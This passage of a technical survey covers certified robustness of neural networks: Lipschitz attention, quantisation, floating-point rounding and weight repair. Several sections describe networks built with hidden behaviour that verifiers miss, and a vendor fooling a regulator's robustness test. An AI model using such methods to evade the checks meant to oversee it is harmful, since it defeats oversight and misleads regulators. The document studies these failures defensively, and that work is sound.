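| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 8 |
| L2 | 1.168 | 1.008 | 12 |
| L2, constant at most 1 | 1.246 | 1.029 | 16 |

The restricted versions nearly matched or slightly beat the ordinary one, but they needed more layers. The comparison somewhat favours L2 attention because it used a fixed learning rate, at which dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers.

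Limiting an attention layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, so that its output changes no faster than its input, does not limit the whole transformer to 1, because each block adds the layer's output to its input. The sum can change up to twice as fast as the input, so multiplying the bounds for 16 blocks gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, before counting the other layers. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, addresses this by scaling down each layer's output before adding it and by replacing layer normalization. The scaling also limits how much each layer can contribute.

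Another option, when the number of tokens is fixed as in many image classifiers, is to divide dot-product attention by the √n bound. For text of varying length, Castin and colleagues warn that dividing by a bound large enough for every length would severely weaken attention on short passages.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output instead of adding it. Their layer computes

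x − η × (attention average of Ay over the context tokens y),

where A supplies both the scores and the values. The average is the slope of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of Ay, the step never moves two queries further apart. With context tokens 0, 10 and −10 and A = 1, the limit on η is 0.02. The attention average has a slope of 66.7 at zero, so the layer's slope is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 ≈ −0.33, which is safely between −1 and 1.

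This design requires smaller steps when tokens are larger, and it ties the model's values to its scores. Furuya and colleagues proved that networks of such layers can still approximate any single-output function that obeys the same Lipschitz limits, for any number of tokens. However, the constant of 1 holds only if the query changes while the context stays fixed. An attacker who alters an image or a prompt usually changes both, and for changes to the context, the theory guarantees a finite constant but not a small one.

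## What does quantisation do to a network's robustness?

The proofs so far treat a network's numbers as exact, but phones, cars and small sensors often run networks on whole numbers of 8 bits or fewer to save memory and energy. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot hardware for 8-bit networks (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*). Quantising a network, which means converting it to such numbers, slightly changes most of its weights and rounds its intermediate results. The device therefore runs a slightly different network from the trained and certified one.

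### Rounding to a grid

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe the usual scheme. It stores a number v as the integer

q = clamp(round(v/s) + z)

and reads it back as s(q − z). The scale s is the step between neighbouring grid values, and z shifts the grid (it is zero in the examples here). The clamp replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest one inside it. With 8 bits there are 256 integers, from −128 to 127, so covering weights between −1 and 1 takes a step of 2/255. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which stands for 0.298. With 4 bits there are only 16 integers, the step is 2/15 and the same weight becomes 0.267.

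For weights between -1 and 1, rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, which is 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.067 at 4 bits. Suppose a linear classifier uses such weights to compute a weighted sum of 100 inputs of size 1. If every rounding error pushes the score the same way, the score shifts by 0.39 at 8 bits and 6.7 at 4 bits, so a margin of 1 guarantees an unchanged classification only at 8 bits. But rounding errors are not chosen adversarially, and they mostly cancel out. If they are random, the typical shift at 4 bits is about 0.4, so most inputs with a margin of 1 would keep their classification.

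Rounding a network's weights moves its decision boundary, which can make some inputs more robust and others less. The toy classifier from the first section has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. On a 3-bit grid with a step of 1.5, the score becomes 3x₁ + 4.5x₂ − 4.5. The distance from the input (1, 0.6) to the boundary rises from 0.08 to 0.22. The input (0, 1), which was 0.2 away on the other side, now lies on the boundary.

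Most quantised networks also round the output of each unit. The hardware adds up the products in a wider register, often of 32 bits, then scales, rounds and clamps the total. The unit's output therefore rises in steps. The slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump, which is a problem for training. Developers can avoid this by quantising only after training, or by using the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the network's answer but ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

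### Does rounding remove a perturbation or magnify it?

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that rounding the unit outputs of a large CIFAR-10 classifier made it more vulnerable to Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack at 8/255, although rounding might be expected to erase small adversarial changes.

| Bits | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
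| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

At 5 bits, accuracy under attack fell by 9 points while ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the loss.

Rounding a value makes any change to it either disappear or become at least one full step. When rounding to whole numbers, a change from 0.3 to 0.4 disappears, but one from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes a change from 0 to 1. In the classifier's first layer, 3-bit rounding shrank the difference between clean and attacked images at radii below about 3/255 and enlarged it at larger radii. The difference also grows as it passes through the network, so a perturbation that starts tiny may be large enough in later layers for rounding to magnify it.

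Rounding the weights adds its own error. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) measures this error by the spectral norm of the change in each weight matrix. Later layers can magnify it too.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to keep the weight matrices nearly orthogonal with the same kind of penalty that Parseval networks use. With this penalty, accuracy under the one-step attack was 50% to 52% at every setting from 1 to 5 bits, and 49% at full precision. Most of the improvement over the original 39% therefore came from the penalty and little from rounding.

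These figures reflect the one-step attack more than the networks' robustness. Projected gradient descent at the same radius cut the accuracy of the original full-precision network to 1% and that of a 1-bit network with the penalty to 4%. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness at this radius for quantisation to reduce.

### Networks that only look robust

Adversarially trained networks have robustness that quantisation could reduce, and Lin and colleagues used them to re-examine a 2018 defence that combined quantisation with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. With 2-bit outputs, this network kept 71% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 51% for a full-precision network. But attacks transferred from a separate network reduced its accuracy to 62%. A direct attack uses more information and should do at least as much damage, so the 71% was a sign that the attack could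 not use the network's gradients. With a capped ReLU in place of tanh, the 2-bit network kept 49% under direct attack, close to the full-precision figure.

The toy classifier that outputs only +1 or −1 has the same problem. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on small devices, warns that this gives a false sense of security.

Costa and Pinto (2024) found that an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier resisted some standard attacks far better than its 32-bit version. In *Breaking TinyML*, a study of 8-bit networks for microcontrollers, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked the same design through a surrogate. They sent the device 50,000 images and trained an ordinary network to imitate its answers. The surrogate agreed with the device on about 83% of images. They then ran projected gradient descent on the surrogate, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested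 the resulting images on the device.

The table gives accuracy under attack. Without an attack, accuracy was between 85% and 88%. All rows except the last come from Costa and Pinto.

| Attack | Output the attacker sees | 8-bit network | 32-bit network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZOO | Scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square, L-infinity version | Scores | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | Answer only | 6.5% | 7.7% |
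| GeoDA | Answer only | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Surrogate | Answer only | 38.0% | 40.2% |

Huckelberry and colleagues' attack worked about as well on the 32-bit network as on the quantised one, which casts doubt on their conclusion that it exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Quantisation seems mainly to have blocked attacks that rely on small differences in the network's scores, which rounding can hide. The two older attacks that need only the network's answer succeeded on both networks, but they changed the 8-bit network's inputs more, by up to 0.08 per pixel value compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the 32-bit network. Quantisation may therefore have given some real protection, or it may only have made the search less efficient.

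On a second task, detecting whether a person is in a photograph, the surrogate attack did much less damage. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7% at 8 bits and from 86.5% to 74.4% at 32 bits. The surrogate attack's practical advantage is speed. Collecting the answers took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the device, while the Square attack would need at least 9 hours for 1,000 images.

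*AERIAL* (2026) compared direct and transferred attacks on 8-bit networks that decode brain signals. Direct attacks reduced one 8-bit network's accuracy to 22.6%, and attacks transferred from its 32-bit version reduced it to 22.8%. The 32-bit version also had 22.8% accuracy under direct attack, so the 8-bit network was no more robust. It also had no hidden weakness, since the transferred attacks should have done clearly better than the direct ones if the 8-bit gradients had been unusable.

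These results suggest that 8-bit rounding changes robustness very little. The large gains in some studies probably come from weak attacks. At 5 bits or fewer, rounding can significantly harm an ordinarily trained network, but good training can prevent most of the harm.

### Why a proof does not carry over

Even a small average effect can invalidate a certificate, because a certificate applies to one particular function and covers every point in the ball. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) measured how often this happens in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 890 units and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked robustness to changes of one or two brightness steps, using Reluplex for the real-numbered network and an exact solver for the quantised ones. The table covers the 244 images for which every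 check finished.

| Bits | Robust with real numbers but not when quantised | Accuracy without attack | True robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 25.0% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

The 25% at 6 bits is less alarming than it looks, because the accuracy figures imply that the network misclassified most of those images even without an attack, which an ordinary test would reveal. The 8-bit result matters more in practice, because accuracy was still above 92% but the real-numbered proof was wrong for 7 of the 244 images. The opposite error also occurred, where the real-numbered network was open to attack and the quantised one was robust.

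Robust accuracy never fell as the number of bits increased, but some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. This can happen because a finer grid may round a number in a different direction. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. Suppose a network answers A whenever a certain value is above 0.3, and that value can fall no lower than 5/16 within the ball. If the network rounds the value before comparing it with 0.3, its answer is robust with one digit or three but not with two.

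Attacking the quantised network directly cannot replace a proof of robustness, because an attack can miss vulnerable images. At 7 bits, an iterated gradient attack missed 4 of the 244 images that the exact solver showed to be vulnerable, though it missed none at 10 bits.

Someone can also deliberately train a network to behave normally at full precision and differently once quantised. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier attack of this kind, though at 8 bits its control network behaved much like the altered one. Tests on the full-precision network alone cannot rule out such an attack.

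### Verifying the integers exactly

Giacobbe and colleagues used an exact solver that encodes every multiplication, shift and clamp in the network as a formula over strings of bits, then searches for an allowed input that changes the network's answer. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits.

Henzinger and colleagues made the search much faster by first computing bounds on the values each unit can take. If the bounds show that a unit can never reach its cap, for example, the solver can skip that case. On a 6-bit digit classifier at the largest radius tested, their method settled 56% of the images, compared with 1% for the earlier method.

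They also proved that exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP, the class that contains verification of real-numbered ReLU networks.

The theorem depends on two conditions:

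- The property to verify may include logical operations on whole strings of bits.
- The problem states the number of bits per value in binary notation, so a number with only 20 binary digits can call for values about a million bits long. The proof uses such enormous values to store one bit for every combination of a set of true-or-false variables.

Neither condition applies to an ordinary robustness check on an 8-bit network. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their logic can express more than the score comparisons such checks usually need. With only 8-bit values, running the network is also a quick way to test a proposed counterexample, which puts the problem back in NP. The theorem therefore does not explain why 8-bit networks are slow to verify. The staircase is a more likely reason, because a ReLU has two straight pieces but an 8-bit unit can have 256 flat ones, and linear programming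 works poorly with so many.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A certificate for the full-precision network can still be useful if we know how far quantisation can move the scores. Suppose that everywhere in the ball, the margin is at least m and quantisation changes each score by at most e. The quantised margin is then at least m − 2e, so the answer is still certified if m is greater than 2e.

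Debbas and colleagues compute such bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of variables that lie between −1 and 1. Values that depend on the same input share variables, so their variations can cancel, which is not possible with intervals. Rounding adds a new variable for the possible error. Debbas and colleagues bound rounding and clamping together, so each unit needs one new variable instead of two. A slower version adds linear constraints to tighten the bounds.

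They tested this on ten ACAS Xu aircraft networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits and compared it with an earlier method that tracks the difference between the two networks symbolically. At an L-infinity radius of 3/256, the bounds on the difference had an average width of 1.4 with constrained zonotopes and 8.5 with the earlier method. At 26/256, the earlier method gave tighter bounds, with an average width of 435 compared with 706 for constrained zonotopes. Plain zonotopes gave looser bounds than constrained ones but took about 0.002 seconds, nearly 300 times faster than the earlier method.

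At a radius of 19/256, the zonotope bounds hardly changed between 6 and 10 bits. Real rounding errors shrink as bits are added, so most of the bounds' width must have come from looseness in the analysis. Such bounds can transfer a certificate from the original network to the quantised one only when the perturbation ball is small.

### Training for the rounded network

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) certify the quantised network directly in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. Their method, QA-IBP, passes intervals through the network's integer operations. For example, suppose a unit computes 3a − 2b, divides the result by 4 and rounds down. If a is between 3 and 5 and b is between 2 and 4, then 3a − 2b is between 1 and 11, and the output is between 0 and 2. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers,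 so the method only needs to apply them to the two ends of each interval.

Training then lowers a loss based on these intervals, using the straight-through estimator. Lechner and colleagues also built a complete verifier that runs on graphics processors. A verifier that keeps splitting the ball must eventually finish, because a quantised network has only finitely many inputs.

In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) present CACTUS, which trains the full-precision network and a compressed version together. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS searches for the most harmful change to the weights within a fixed limit and trains against that. If the limit is at least half a quantisation step, it covers any change that rounding makes to the weights. Xu and Singh prove that the loss under the worst allowed change is then at least as high as the quantised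 network's loss. The gradient search only approximates the worst change, so the trained network still needs a separate verifier. The theorem also does not cover the rounding of unit outputs.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SABR is the certified training method described earlier, which ignores quantisation.

| Training method | Full precision | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
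| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SABR | 35.1% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| QA-IBP | 22.5% | – | 20.8% |
| CACTUS | 32.7% | 31.9% | 28.8% |

CACTUS lost 2.4 points at full precision but kept most of its certified accuracy at 8 bits. It took 365 minutes to train, compared with 296 for SABR.

SABR's large loss at 16-bit precision is probably not typical. Sixteen-bit floating-point numbers keep about three significant digits, which is normally enough to leave a network almost unchanged, yet SABR lost two thirds of its certified accuracy. In another of Xu and Singh's tests, on a larger network and 200 classes of photographs at 4/255, 8-bit quantisation lowered SABR's certified accuracy only from 18.7% to 16.5%. CACTUS fell from 18.2% to 17.3%, so it still did better than SABR after quantisation, but by less than one point.

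## Do certificates hold once a network runs in floating-point arithmetic?

Even without quantisation, most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. A typical certificate applies to an ideal network that never rounds, and the program that produces the certificate usually rounds its own calculations too.

### One sum with two answers

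A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. The 32-bit format has 24 significant digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that. Take the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0. The 64-bit format has 53 significant bits, so it stores 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and gives 1. The order of operations also matters. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel first.

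Each unit in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. Floating-point arithmetic rounds each result, so a different order can give a different sum. The differences are usually tiny, because rounding in 32-bit arithmetic normally changes each result by at most one part in about 17 million. But a certificate is supposed to hold without exception, so even a tiny difference could invalidate it.

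Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. The verifier's own rounding errors may make its result wrong even for the ideal network, computed in exact arithmetic. Or the result may be right for the ideal network but wrong for the one that actually runs in floating point.

The toy classifier shows how rounding in the verifier can make a certificate false. The input (3, 1) is exactly 1.6 from the boundary, but 1.6 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.600000024. A program that reports this number as the certified radius certifies some points on the wrong side of the boundary.

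The network a verifier checks can differ from the one that runs even before any rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers typically read an exported or recompiled copy of a network, and that what this copy computes can depend on the version of the software that made it.

### False proofs from verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit rounding systematically. They attacked certificates that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, produced for small adversarially trained networks. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so the smallest margin in the perturbation ball was close to zero. Rounding then often pushed the margin below zero when they randomly changed pixel values by about 0.0000002.

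Researchers tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library. They found false certificates in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. One fast graphics-processor method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

CROWN uses looser bounds and could not certify any of the dimmed digits, so it produced no false certificates for them. But it did produce false certificates when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves.

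In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues chose weights that gave a network hidden behaviour, which a complete verifier missed because of numerical errors in its optimisation solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity later ran the same test on eight verifier configurations in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Three missed the behaviour, and all three relied on some form of optimisation.

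In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for violations of certified radii around unaltered test images by trying many points just inside the computed radius. The search succeeded about half the time on random linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. However, the computer also rounds the length of each perturbation, so some of these points may have been outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues counted only perturbations certain to be within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%. For classifiers that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, the highest rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.

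The tests on neural networks used only the more lenient count. For a network trained in the ordinary way, a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 attacked digits. The attack moved in steps of 0.00001 and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, so these adversarial images were almost on the decision boundary.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the reported radius is not always enough, because errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. A sound remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower limit of every interval down and the upper limit up. The program then reports the lower limit for the radius, which is about 1.5999999 for the toy classifier. The method stopped every attack on the random linear classifiers.

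### Noise that leaves a trace

Rounding can do much more damage to randomised smoothing, because it undermines the theorem behind the certificate. The theorem relies on noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping, so that the votes at one image give information about the votes at the other. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that rounding can almost eliminate this overlap.

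When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits can show that the sum came from one value and not from another only 2/255 away. For a single pixel value, about 99% of the sums can arise from both. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If two images differ in this way in half of them, the chance that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

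A base classifier could therefore respond to these traces and ignore the picture. In an example with a single input number, standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although the answer changed at a distance of 0.82. Voráček and Hein also proved that a classifier could get 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. (They grouped the ten classes into two.)

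One remedy avoids floating-point noise. It calculates the probability that a noisy pixel would round to each whole brightness level, then uses random integers to draw a level with those probabilities. Because the sample is a whole number, it has no extra digits that could contain a trace of the original pixel. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same noise for every image, and 31.7 seconds when it didn't.

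The new method changed an existing smoothed classifier's certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the classifier probably did not rely on the traces.

### Flaws in the GloRo certifier

The calculation behind a Lipschitz certificate is short, but the code for it can still have errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the code for GloRo networks.

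The worst flaw was a bug in how the code rescaled numbers while estimating Lipschitz constants, which made the estimates far too low for networks with very small weights in one layer. To trigger the bug, Tobler and colleagues altered the weights of a digit classifier that had no robust training. The code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the code certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius. Only the third flaw came from rounding, which could turn the computed constant into zero when weights were tiny.

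The code also estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which is unsafe for certification because it can underestimate them. Power iteration starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. This turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the final vector. That factor can't exceed the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

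Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces M by MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's, and repeats this several times. It then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never below the spectral norm, and takes one square root for each repetition. The table compares the two methods for a layer that stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 1.8, with power iteration starting halfway between the two directions.

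| Iterations | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.903 | 2.691 |
| 1 | 1.923 | 2.269 |
| 2 | 1.942 | 2.092 |
| 3 | 1.958 | 2.021 |

The correct value is 2. A certificate based on 1.958 would give a radius about 2% too large, and one based on 2.021 would give a radius about 1% too small.

Leino and colleagues ran power iteration to convergence, with a tolerance of 0.00001, before reporting their certified accuracies, so the underestimate was probably small. Tobler and colleagues' results support this. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On three GloRo-trained networks, their certifier gave certified accuracies only 0.01 to 0.22 points below those from the original code.

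The proof in Dafny rules out bugs and rounding errors in the certifier, assuming a few standard mathematical facts. But the proof models the network as computing with real numbers.

### A correct proof about the wrong network

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval arithmetic with careful rounding.

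In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gives exactly 2. No step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic returns 2 as both the lower and upper bound. But a computer that adds 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 and gets 0, which is outside the interval. The interval is reliable only if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the computer that runs the network.

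Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on such differences. The classifiers were 98.11% accurate when the behaviour was inactive and 0.11% accurate when it was active. The table shows how many of ten verifier configurations missed the behaviour in tests on 100 images.

| What activates the behaviour | Configurations that missed it |
| --- | --- |
| A different precision | 10 of 10 |
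| A different order, easiest version | 0 of 10 |
| A different order, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| A different order, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

Changing an ordinary setting, such as the batch size, can activate the behaviour. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, the order-dependent network that was easiest to activate had 0.11% accuracy when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. The version that was hardest to activate stayed inactive in all eight settings tested. The verifiers still failed to cover an order of operations that a computer could use, but nobody has seen that failure occur.

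Verifying with exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the verifier would correctly describe the ideal network, where the hidden behaviour doesn't exist. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, can miss it.

### Are loose certificates loose enough?

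Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, which might leave enough margin to absorb rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on three 32-bit image classifiers that had been checked with Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

Murray first found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, around inputs moved close to the decision boundary. A more realistic search, using unaltered test images, ordinary 8-bit pixel values and standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, found none for the naturally trained networks. That search used projected gradient descent, so it could have missed some.

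Murray then chose weights that produce very large intermediate values. These values cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, so the certificates and accuracy hardly change. In 32-bit arithmetic they leave rounding errors, as in the sum with 2²⁴, and the errors in the scores grew about a million times larger. At the standard radii, the search now found false certificates for 24 handwritten digits (0.25% of those certified), 204 Fashion MNIST clothing images (2.5%) and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9%). The altered digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

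### A separate allowance for rounding

Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant can't account for it. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on rounding error.

The bound starts with a single sum of n products. In 32-bit arithmetic, and barring overflow or extremely small results, its rounding error is at most

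((1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values).

This bound holds for any order of addition. If the four products are 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴, the bound is about 8. The true total is 2, so the computed total must be between about −6 and 10, a range that includes both the 0 and the 2 from the earlier example. The worst order may be hard to find exactly, but a looser bound that covers every order is easy to compute. Large values that cancel are dangerous because the error bound depends on the size of the terms, not the size of the total.

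Murray's certifier then works through the network layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error before a layer, the largest error after it is

αD + β.

Here α is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values entering the layer. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can represent.

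The bound must hold twice, because the certifier sees the computed margin at the original input and has to guarantee a positive computed margin at every other input in the ball. Let E₁ be the largest rounding error in the margin at the original input and E₂ the largest anywhere in the ball. With Lipschitz constant L for the margin and radius ε, the certificate requires

computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

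In the toy classifier, the margin is 8 and L is 5. If E₁ and E₂ were both 0.1, a radius of 1.5 would pass, because 8 − 7.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A radius of 1.58 would fail, because 8 − 7.9 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The worst-case errors are often much larger than the real ones. Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit ones. This tightens the bound without weakening the guarantee. The table shows certified accuracy for five 32-bit networks.

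| Data | L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bound | Bound with measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the possible rounding errors are larger than for the letters and digits, while the certified radius is less than half as large. The rounding errors can be larger because CIFAR-10 images have more and larger input values, with a typical L2 length of 29 compared with 10. Network size is not the cause, since both networks have the same hidden layers.

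Murray also compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding. ERAN adds an allowance for each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers. Even in a version that undercounted 32-bit rounding, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%. The two tools certify different perturbations, so the drop in each tool's accuracy is more informative than the difference between the tools.

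The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false and certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with malicious weights. It first computes each network's spectral norms, mostly in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on the errors, which takes seconds to minutes. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Certifying each input then takes a few milliseconds.

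The guarantee still assumes that the certifier implements the mathematics correctly. Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, a program for verifying proofs, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Its calculations for the ideal network matched the Dafny certifier's output on three networks. The theory also assumes standard floating-point rules, which some software breaks by replacing extremely small results with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover that case but has not checked the extension in Rocq. The theory does not cover combined operations or specialised hardware.

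### When does the problem matter?

For an honestly trained network on known 32-bit hardware, rounding seems to be a minor problem at the radii people usually care about. Murray's search found no false certificates at those radii, and correcting the smoothing procedure hardly changed its results. The main exceptions are inputs very close to the edge of what a verifier can prove. An attacker who can choose the original input can search for such inputs, as Jia and Rinard did.

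Changing the software also rarely alters the answers of a network built without malicious intent. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared networks before and after optimisation by two compilers, programs that speed up a network partly by reordering its arithmetic. They sampled small random perturbations around each input and tested whether the two versions disagreed on more than one in 1,000 of them. Of 840 checks, 817 confirmed that the rate was no higher than this, 19 were inconclusive and 4 found a higher rate. However, random samples are weak evidence about inputs chosen by an attacker, so the 817 results do not extend a worst-case certificate to the compiled network.

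The problem is much more serious when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat. Voráček and Hein describe a company that prepares a classifier to pass a regulator's robustness test on known images. The regulator would not detect the deception from the classifier's normal accuracy and high certified accuracy. Regulators should use a certifier that accounts for rounding and specify the number format and software the certificate covers. For networks that run entirely on integers, exact verification of the integer operations avoids floating-point error.

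If the hardware is unknown, even a certificate that accounts for rounding may not apply. Murray's bound covers any order of addition, but only for a stated precision and standard rounding rules. It does not reduce certified accuracy with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers it is so loose that it certifies nothing on any of the networks tested. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error. Murray leaves a bound for that case to future work.

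## Can a weakness in a trained network be repaired for good?

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the developer knows the network has a fault. Training a new network is expensive, and the original data may no longer be available. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the existing network by continuing its training on the inputs it got wrong. This does not guarantee that the network will handle those inputs correctly, or that it will still be right on inputs it handled correctly before.

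Provable repair is a stricter task. The developer lists inputs, or whole regions of inputs, and the answer required for each, and a program looks for the smallest change to the weights that produces all of those answers. Developers hope that a small change will not affect the network's other answers.

### The smallest change to the weights

Verification normally holds the weights fixed and searches over inputs. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues instead held the failing inputs fixed and used a verifier to search over changes to the weights. They changed only one layer because changing two at once would multiply unknowns together. Repeating the search with tighter limits on the size of the change finds the smallest one that works. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach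 to several layers.

A small change to the weights can have large effects. Goldberger and colleagues used a digit classifier that gave deliberately odd answers to 100 abstract images. These answers served as a hidden watermark that lets a vendor recognise its own network. The researchers changed the answers by editing only the last layer, keeping the largest change to any weight as small as possible. Changing the answer to one image lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to 87% on average. Changing five answers lowered it to 59%, and changing all 100 lowered it to 5%.

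In the plotted case, almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights changed slightly. Minimising the sum of the changes instead altered only one weight. With this method, accuracy after removing one watermark averaged 94%, but was 56% in the worst case.

### Separating the regions from the values

Take a network with one input x and one ReLU unit, whose score is

1 − ReLU(2x − 2).

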